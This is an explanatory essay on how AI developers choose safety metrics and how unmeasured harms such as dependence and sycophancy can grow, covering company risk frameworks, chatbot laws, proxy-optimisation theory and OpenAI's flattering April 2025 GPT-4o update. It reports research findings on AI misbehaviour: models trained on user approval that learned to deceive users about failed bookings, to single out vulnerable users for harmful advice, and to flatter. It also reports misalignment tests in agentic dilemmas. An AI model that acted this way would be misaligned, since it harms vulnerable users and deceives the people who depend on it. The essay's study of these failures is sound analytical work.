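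The criteria would exclude most forms of dependence, however common they became. If a chatbot had 100 million users and one in a thousand lost most of their friends because of it, 100,000 people would be harmed. None of them would have died, and few courts or doctors would call the loss a grave injury. The damage would reach $200 billion only if each person's loss were valued at $2 million. The harm would probably fail the last criterion too, since it builds up slowly and people can make new friends.

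A few people apply these rules. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the descriptions of each risk and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The company also takes advice from academics, industry bodies and the American government. It does not mention asking the people who use ChatGPT which harms it should track.

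Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company took precautions. The company told Axios that it had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025), and it later published experiments of this kind (Google DeepMind, 2026).

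A difference in criteria may explain much of this disagreement. Google asks whether a model could plausibly lead to severe harm, and doesn't require the harm to be sudden or irreversible. The current version of its policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), describes manipulation as a slower danger than the others, and one that society has some defences against. Google uses this to argue against very costly security for models capable of manipulation, but still keeps manipulation on the list.

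Google's manipulation category is still narrow. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts", causing harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm from weapons and misaligned models, but not from manipulation. A model that talked a few thousand people into bad financial decisions might therefore fall below all of this policy's thresholds, although Google has other safety policies that could apply.

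### What the law adds

Lawmakers have started to address harms that developers left out of their evaluations. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions and so distort their behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

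The ban is much broader than the companies' definitions because it can apply even when distortion is the effect of a technique but not its purpose, and harm to one person can be enough. But Article 5 does not prescribe a test for the practice it prohibits. A regulator would have to show that the system impaired someone's decision and that significant harm followed or was likely. The chatbot's reply to Jonas about the pub quiz would almost certainly not qualify, and nobody has kept the kind of record a regulator would need to judge the whole three months.

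The code of practice under the same Act deals with testing more directly. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they meet their obligations. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that they must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The code has changed companies' written policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in the EU and California. It restores manipulation to a list from which the company had removed it a year earlier, which fits the interviewee's remark about regulation.

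It has had less effect on what they test. For the other three risks, OpenAI estimates severity and probability and describes three tiers of increasing danger. For manipulation it does neither, and calls its approach exploratory. It also defines manipulation mainly as influence operations and election interference, and argues that monitoring after release suits these better than testing before release.

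OpenAI's argument is reasonable for influence operations. A campaign to sway an election uses many coordinated accounts, and each post may look like something an ordinary supporter would write, so testing the model's replies one by one before release would reveal little about the coordination. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that manipulates the person it is talking to, because evaluators can study such conversations before release. Monitoring also leaves the evidence with the company, so outsiders may never see any figures.

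OpenAI's list may still change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework after a model came close to the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still covered the same three categories as in April 2025.

American states have done the most to regulate dependence, mostly for children. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most of the twelve deal with telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to users in crisis, and stopping chatbots from posing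 as licensed professionals.

California's SB 243 shows how a law can create a metric. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in crisis or if the operator gets better at noticing them. It also won't include anyone who is lonely but not suicidal.

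The laws of autumn 2026 address dependence more directly. In September, California added SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The governor also signed limits on chatbot sessions as part of the same set of bills (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

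In October, New York banned twelve categories of chatbot features for minors, effective 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The banned features include encouraging self-harm and pretending to be human. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) lists others that companies have often treated as selling points, such as flattery, simulated emotions and bringing up something a child confided the day before. The bill's sponsor was concerned about chatbots that act sad when young users leave, so that the users feel guilty and keep talking.

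When a law bans a feature, no one has to prove that it harmed a particular child. But a company can remove the feature and comply fully without anyone finding out whether teenagers see more of their friends as a result. These protections don't cover most adults, though Brinsa notes that users in New York will get the child's version until they prove their age. A first-year student like Jonas could opt out by showing that he is eighteen.

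### Should the list stay short?

There are good reasons to keep the list short, mainly the severity of the harms on it. If an AI system created a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. No plausible number of missed social events compares with that. A company can also correct a chatbot that encourages dependence, but no one can recall a virus once it has spread. With limited money and few qualified testers, it makes sense to start with the harms that can't be undone.

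This argument supports spending more on catastrophic risks, but it doesn't justify spending close to nothing on everything else. A company that already runs dozens of tests for biological weapons may learn more from its first serious study of dependence than from another weapons test. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety work covers many harms below the threshold for severe harm. The disagreement is therefore about how much attention those harms get and whether the public sees the results.

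Supporters of a short list can also argue that listing a harm is of little use if nobody can measure it well. A poor test may be worse than none if it falsely reassures people. Reuel and colleagues, who want more reporting, concede that pressure to fill gaps could produce superficial compliance and that new requirements could burden small developers most.

Requiring harms to be measurable can become circular, because a harm without a good test stays off the list, and nobody pays to develop a good test for a harm that isn't listed. OpenAI partly addresses this with its "research categories", which are risks that don't yet meet the criteria but for which it is developing better measurements. It put nuclear weapons and long-range autonomy in these categories. It could have put persuasion there too, but left it out of both the main list and the research categories.

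Some harms considered unmeasurable may just not have a test yet. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health difficulties, covering long conversations and indirect hints as well as open requests for help. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the required standard in 12.5% of replies. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for OpenAI's model, largely because Yu and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's platform had 59% of the use and Anthropic's had 3%.

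These estimates are rough because they depend on assumptions about how often teenagers talk to chatbots, and because the LLM judge agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled items. The benchmark also scores only the chatbots' replies, so it cannot show how any teenager was affected. Still, it suggests that a small academic team can produce a usable first test for a sensitive, long-running harm, which makes it harder for a large company to claim that the task is impossible.

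The objection from freedom would hold even if measurement were easy. Adults may spend their evenings as they like. Some prefer a chatbot to a pub quiz, just as others prefer television or a novel, and a company that scored its customers' friendships could easily end up nagging them or spying on them. On this view, a developer should prevent crimes and catastrophes and leave the rest to its users.

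That is a strong argument against forcing Jonas to log off, but a weaker one against studying what happens to people like him. Adults can weigh a risk only if they know about it, and manipulation interferes with the judgement that others are supposed to respect. The worry about spying is serious if companies measure dependence by searching private conversations, but it mostly disappears if researchers ask volunteers, who can say no.

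Waiting also makes the effects of chatbots harder to measure. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on social media's harms, argues that solid evidence came too late, after a generation had grown up with social media. Researchers still disagree about how serious those harms were, but the concern about timing applies to chatbots regardless. To find out what chatbots change in people's lives, researchers need to know what those lives were like beforehand, and people who have never used a chatbot are getting harder to find.

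Much of the dispute goes away if developers decide separately whether to measure a harm and whether to let it block a release. Blocking a release is costly, so a company can reasonably reserve it for a few severe risks with well-tested thresholds. Measuring a harm requires much less justification. A developer could keep its three tracked categories unchanged and still ask a thousand volunteers, in September and again in December, how many people they had spoken to that week.

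## How does the choice of metric change what a model learns?

Developers use scores while building a model, so a metric can change the model even if it never blocks a release. The metric's effect on a harm it leaves out depends on how developers use the score and whether the behaviour that raises the score also worsens the harm.

### How a score reaches the model

A metric changes what a model learns most directly when developers use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is users' approval, and lonely students prefer replies that say a quiet night is fine to replies that suggest an hour at the pub quiz. After thousands of updates, the model will less often suggest going out, even if nobody at the company wants this or knows about it.

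Developers also use metrics to choose between versions of a model. They train it several times with different data or settings, save copies during training, and keep the copy with the best score. In 2025, OpenAI often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one updated model. Choosing between versions doesn't alter any of them, so it can only favour behaviour that at least one version already shows.

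When a model fails a test, the developer may train it on examples of good behaviour in similar situations. In May 2026, Anthropic reported on a test of "agentic misalignment", which puts a model working as an agent into an ethical dilemma and checks whether it acts against people's interests. Training on similar dilemmas lowered the measured rate of bad behaviour but did not reduce misalignment in automated audits that Anthropic had kept out of the training. Anthropic calls such fixes risky because the developer loses a test that could detect the problem and gets little safety in return. Similarly, a developer could train a model on 500 good replies to lonely students, and the model could then pass a test about lonely students while still encouraging a retired widower to stay at home.

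A release gate is a limit a model must meet before it goes to users. The gate changes only models that fail, because they go back for more training, and the staff will naturally work on whatever is holding up the launch. Not every safety test is a gate. In May 2025, OpenAI used its tests of deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to stop a release.

Repeated attempts also make a pass/fail evaluation less reliable. Suppose a chatbot encourages dependence in 6% of conversations and passes if an evaluator finds at most three failures in 100 conversations. It has about a 14% chance of passing by luck. If the developer makes small changes that leave the true rate at 6% and tests again, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is about 54%. To correct for this, the developer would need to count failures from earlier tests as evidence too, even if each test uses new conversations.

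### Paying for what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991), an economics paper, is about an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites it and describes choosing a reward for an AI system as a closely related problem.

Suppose a teacher is willing to work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and doesn't mind how the time is divided. Pupils need to practice for tests and to learn to ask their own questions, and in this example the benefit to them is the product of the hours spent on each. The school asks for 20 hours of each and the teacher agrees, so the benefit is 20 × 20 = 400. The school then adds a bonus for test scores. Every hour moved to test practice now earns the teacher more money for no extra effort, so the teacher moves all of them, and the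 benefit falls to 40 × 0 = 0. It would still be zero if the bonus persuaded the teacher to work 50 hours, all on test practice.

Under these assumptions, the school should pay no bonus, even though it can measure test scores accurately. More generally, Holmström and Milgrom found that employers should weaken the incentive for a measurable task when it competes for effort with an important task they can't measure. The result depends on that competition, and a teacher who loves pupils' questions would keep some time for them despite the bonus.

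The comparison is loose because a language model doesn't have a limited number of working hours to divide between tasks. Some aims do compete within a reply, since a model cannot both agree that the Earth is flat and correct the mistake. But a model can get better at arithmetic without getting ruder.

The theory better fits the people who build the model. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that tasks with checkable answers let developers make quick progress but also concentrate their efforts on areas with a single criterion of success.

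### When an incomplete measure ends in a loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a stronger result about AI systems that optimise an incomplete proxy. They describe the world by *L* attributes that people care about, with higher values being better. The state of the world is the list of these values, *s*. Their assumptions are:

- People's utility, *U*(*s*), is continuous and rises with every attribute.
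- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Once the resources have run out, improving one attribute means giving up some of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. The system keeps optimising until the proxy is as high as the resources allow, or pushes it up without limit.

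The theorem needs two further conditions. For any level of utility *u*, however low, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. The floor of an omitted attribute must also be low enough for that *u*. The system will then eventually bring utility down to *u* or below, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

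In the proof, a state is acceptable if its utility is at least *u*. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. Slightly reducing an omitted attribute of that state, such as users' friendships, frees resources that the system can use to increase a measured attribute, such as clicks. The proxy doesn't include friendships, so its score rises above that of every acceptable state, which means the new state cannot be acceptable. A system that keeps raising its proxy towards the maximum must eventually pass the best acceptable score, and every state with a higher score has utility below *u*. The floor has to be low enough that some friendship is left to take away.

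Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only the first two in the proxy. Here is one path the system could take, with starting values chosen for illustration and floors of zero:

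| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy keeps rising, but utility rises and then falls below where it began. A designer who checked the system halfway would conclude that the proxy was a good one, because until then utility would have risen with it.

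The system can avoid the loss by leaving the omitted attributes unchanged, because every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. That is hard to arrange when nobody has listed those attributes. People can also change the proxy over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend including the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility from spending slightly more of the limited resources on them. In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value *x* is 1/(2*x*). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for the other two, so the proxy contains the right pair. Midway, the sensitivity of all four is 0.1, and the designers should stop optimizing the proxy.

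This works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The designers must also know how diversity and well-being are doing, so someone has to measure them from time to time, even if the measurements never become part of the reward.

The theorem shows that a decline eventually begins, but not when, so a product could improve for years first. It also assumes fixed resources, whereas better training methods might raise all four attributes together. The theorem therefore implies that a rising score is poor evidence that a chatbot isn't getting worse for its users, but it doesn't prove that any particular chatbot is getting worse.

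### Choosing the best of sixteen

Developers usually choose between a limited number of versions, and for that case a simpler calculation shows how large the effect might be. Suppose a developer trains 16 versions of a companion chatbot and releases the one that users like most. The versions also differ in a harm that nobody measures, such as how much contact users lose with their friends. Put satisfaction and harm on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The expected harm of a version with satisfaction *m* is then ρ*m*, so for the winner of *n* versions:

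expected harm = ρ × expected highest satisfaction among *n* versions

The expected highest value among 16 is about 1.77. The table gives the change in expected harm, in standard deviations, compared with picking a version at random:

| Versions | Expected highest satisfaction | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | +0.17 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | +0.31 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | +0.53 | 0 | −0.53 |
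| 100 | 2.51 | +0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +0.97 | 0 | −0.97 |

If satisfaction and harm are unrelated, choosing versions by satisfaction neither raises nor lowers harm on average. If the versions people like best also tend to do less harm, the developer reduces harm without measuring it. Choosing by satisfaction increases harm on average only when the correlation between the two, ρ, is positive, and nobody can find out whether it is without measuring harm in at least some versions.

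The effect of a 0.53 standard deviation increase depends on how much the versions differ. Suppose that on average 2% of users lose touch with most of their friends, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between versions. The winner's expected rate is then about 2.26%, or about 26,000 more people among ten million users. If the standard deviation were 0.05 points, the increase would be about 2,600 people.

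A developer who can measure the harm can fix the problem with little loss of satisfaction. At ρ = 0.3, subtracting 0.3 times the harm from the satisfaction score makes the new score uncorrelated with harm. The winner is then expected to be no more harmful than average, and its expected satisfaction falls only from 1.77 to 1.69. This assumes the developer can measure harm accurately, which is the difficult part.

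Training on a reward signal can change a model's behaviour much more than choosing between 16 finished versions can, because each update changes which replies the model writes next. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences supply the reward, increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the original model's high-reward replies. For example, suppose 20 out of 100 replies to a question agree with the user's mistake. Training towards the ten highest-scoring replies will make agreement more common if four of them agree with the mistake, and rarer if only one does.

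The paper also reports that this imbalance, measured in several models and datasets, predicted the direction in which behaviour changed. A developer could run the same check before training. But someone has to label the sycophantic replies first, so the check works only for a failure the developer has already thought of.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model rewarded for user approval can learn to manipulate and deceive users. They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that is now long out of date, so the experiment is more useful for showing how this can happen than for judging current products.

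Other language models played the users and rated the conversations from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on those labels, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They kept going until the ratings levelled off and then tested the copy with the highest ratings, as a developer would. (OpenAI later used real thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one of ChatGPT's reward signals.)

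Simulated users talked to the model about personal problems, asked it to book tickets, sought advice on risky decisions and raised political questions. In most cases the model behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users to take drugs or steal if they wanted encouragement. When the booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through. It left out the dangers of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views.

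Most people who talk about a drinking problem would probably not give a thumbs-up to a reply telling them to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the conversations about personal problems with only 2% of users rewarding harmful replies. The model received notes about each user, which described this 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage these users' harmful habits while giving everyone else suitable advice.

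A small group can have this much influence because extreme ratings count for more in training. If a developer ranks all conversations together and uses the top sixteenth (6.25%) as good examples, a 2% group whose conversations all fall in that top sixteenth supplies almost a third of the examples. The harmful replies don't lower other users' ratings, because the model doesn't give those users such replies.

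The model could learn to target vulnerable users even without the word "gullible" in the notes. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage bad habits in people who liked red. In another follow-up, the two groups opened with identical messages and differed only in how they reacted later. The model gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

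Williams and colleagues then ran standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies, the trained models often scored much the same as the original model. When only 2% of users had rewarded them, the scores did not differ. This is probably because the benchmark prompts contained nothing to identify a vulnerable user, so they did not trigger the harmful behaviour.

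The researchers tried to fix the problem in two ways. First, they added examples from public safety datasets, making up as much as 75% of the training data. Benchmark scores improved, but the model remained about as harmful as before in conversations about personal problems. They also had an LLM judge remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in bad weather.

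The researchers chose situations in which they expected harmful behaviour to be rewarded. The booking tool always failed, and users who took risky advice had a good experience afterwards. They note that both conditions are unrealistic, and no real person took part. The experiment therefore can't show how often such behaviour occurs in products, but it does show that a model can score well on benchmarks while seriously harming one user in fifty, which is a problem for any developer who relies on averages.

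### Training for warmth

Training a model for a quality as unobjectionable as warmth can also cause harm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's replies warmer without changing the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original version.

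The warm models made more mistakes on every kind of question. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals depended on what else the user wrote. It widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When users stated a false belief, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. The wider gap for sad users matters for companion chatbots, whose users are more likely than most to say they are sad.

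The same models did about as well as before on benchmarks of general knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics (GSM8K), except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who had only those three results would have seen little reason to worry. But the models did worse on the trivia and medical questions even without any emotional message, and those questions also came from popular public benchmarks. A developer could therefore have caught part of the problem with existing tests, but would have needed new ones to see how much worse it was for sad users.

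To check whether any retraining would have raised error rates as much, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the larger models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates that changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but this explained little of their higher error rates. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, also raised error rates, but by less and not as consistently.

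The main challenge to this finding came in October 2026. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the cause is mostly the training data. They rebuilt the set of conversations at about ten times the size and added a control that Ibrahim and colleagues had not used, which was to train on the original replies without changing their tone. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B included:

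| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 39% | 25% | 41% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 50% | 34% | 42% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 59% | 57% | 56% |

Higher scores are better. On the first three tests, training on the original replies lowered scores at least as much as training on the warm ones, so warmth can't fully explain the drops. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the mismatch between long conversations in the training data and short questions in the tests. When they trained on a smaller set of examples that matched the tests, most of the drops shrank or disappeared.

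Honesty was an exception. With the matched examples, warm training lowered MASK scores by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. Adapting the tone to the task lowered scores less for Llama and DeepSeek and raised Qwen's by 20 points. MASK has only 125 items in this comparison, so the smaller differences may be chance, but warm training lowered scores in all three models.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues retrained only models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, which may lose abilities more easily in any retraining, while the cold control used models with 32 billion or more. Shi and colleagues also turned some of the questions into multiple choice, which leaves a model less room to soften a correction. For now, the best reading is that retraining itself causes much of the damage in small models, and that a warm style adds to it in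 some tasks, especially where honesty means contradicting someone. Training large models on both warm and unchanged replies would be a fairer test.

Other results suggest that the effect depends on the model and the task. Shi and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm reduced its trivia score from 73% to 62%, but telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided the loss. The general warmth instruction raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halved its medical reasoning score. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had models play 275 characters and found more sycophancy in the more agreeable ones. However, models were usually less sycophantic when playing a character than by default, so how sycophantic an agreeable character appears depends on whether it is compared with other characters or with the ordinary chatbot.

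### Can good behaviour spread beyond the tests?

So far, the unmeasured behaviour has mostly got worse. It could also improve if training for one good quality encouraged others, which would mean a negative ρ in the 16-version calculation.

The best evidence on this question comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), which rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and fairness in realistic conversations about health, law, business and other subjects. According to OpenAI, these conversations made up a small fraction of the training data, and the rest was standard. The comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power for reinforcement learning.

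The trained model scored 0.607 on the trained traits, up from 0.406 in the comparison model. More importantly, it did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations built independently of this training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Their subjects included deception, attempts to exploit flaws in the reward, health and mental health. The model also became less deceptive when using tools, although the trait training had not covered tool use.

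This suggests that effort put into a measured quality does not always take effort away from an unmeasured one. It also supports training for broad traits over fixing one failed test at a time. Anthropic similarly found that training its Claude models on documents about the principles it wants them to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved their behaviour outside the situations described, whereas training them on dilemmas like those in the test had not.

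The same training examples can also lead to different values. In another experiment, Anthropic gave models different documents explaining the reasons behind the behaviour they were about to learn, then trained them on identical examples of preferences about cheese. The models then expressed different preferences about art, transport and politics, in line with their documents. A metric based only on the cheese answers could not have distinguished the models.

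These experiments make it less likely that developers must measure every harm separately, but they don't show which harms a developer can safely leave out. The OpenAI model failed to beat the comparison model on nine of the 53 evaluations, and nobody could have identified those nine without running them. The evaluations also scored only the models' behaviour, not its effects on users. Broad training might well help someone like Jonas, but it might also produce an honest and fair chatbot whose company he enjoys so much that he still stays in every night.

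## How did a flattering ChatGPT update pass its tests?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The best sources are OpenAI's post of 2 May 2025 and a New York Times investigation from that November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

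OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once about unearned praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

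OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy, but its release process didn't test for it. As Fortune pointed out, the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, said that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them".

### What each check showed

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety and tried those out on users. The winner was a version that staff called HH. These are the checks it went through:

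| Check | What it measured | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harms by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | HH was among the highest-scoring candidates |
| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return daily |
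| Expert testers | How the model comes across to experienced staff who talk to it at length | Some said it felt "slightly off" |
| Sycophancy test | Nothing, because the release process had no such test | No result |

The safety evaluations were unlikely to catch the problem because they focused on attacks on the model, and a user who enjoys hearing that his business plan is brilliant isn't attacking it. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study heavy users' well-being, but it had not yet made that research part of the release process.

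The A/B tests measured users' reactions, mainly whether they liked the model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH stood out partly because users came back to it daily. OpenAI had started tracking usage closely in early 2023, and by April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. The student Jonas, who came back every evening, would have counted in HH's favour.

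The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, though the two accounts differ on how close. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem internally but never formally objected. In that case, OpenAI's managers had a more specific warning available than "slightly off" suggests.

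### How users' approval outweighed the main reward

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company initially thought that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

One of the changes was an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It has not published the weights, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the model can answer the question about the cereal café honestly or flatteringly, and each reward signal scores the two replies from 0 to 1:

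| | Main reward | Users' approval | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 40% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The main reward always scores the honest reply higher. The honest reply also has the higher total score when approval has 20% of the weight, but the flattering reply overtakes it at about 29% and is ahead at 40%. If two separate changes each moved 20% of the weight to approval, a developer who tested each change alone would see no problem, but the model would start to flatter once both were in place.

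Users' votes are often a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is more of a problem. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), a researcher who writes about training language models, understands why a frustrated user would vote a reply down but wonders who regularly votes one up. Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answer. For example, someone who asks about their own business plan wants to hear that it is good, while another rater might judge it more coolly.

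OpenAI had relied on users' preferences well before this update. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model. Engineers therefore kept training on users' choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

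ChatGPT's memory feature may have made the sycophancy worse for some people. OpenAI saw cases in which memory increased sycophancy, but had no evidence that it did so in general. Lambert notes that this effect is very hard to test, because the chatbot remembers different things about each user and an evaluator would have to invent personas covering the whole range of normal use.

The A/B test was also a weak check because OpenAI had used thumbs-up votes both to help train HH and to help judge it. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery should do well on such a test.

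### A missing test or an overruled warning?

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI didn't know the model was breaking the company's own rules because it hadn't run the right tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy and concluded that it urgently needed to speed up that work. Some experts were astonished that OpenAI didn't already have such a test, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

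The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the people who had talked to the model. OpenAI's description of the decision supports this. The company considered holding back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but released it because the users who had tried it liked it. It later said the release was "the wrong call".

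The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the only problem was a missing test, OpenAI could fix it by building one, but a sycophancy test would not necessarily have stopped HH. OpenAI's tests for deception did not usually block a release. Adler similarly questioned what the tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. A score slightly worse than the previous model's might not have outweighed a clear win with users.

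The decision to overrule the testers is easier to understand from inside the company. Lambert estimates that a release like this involves hundreds of signals, nearly all of which looked good, and notes that models often have odd quirks. Researchers spend their careers improving numbers and tend to trust what they can measure. OpenAI might have released very few updates if it had delayed every one that seemed strange to someone.

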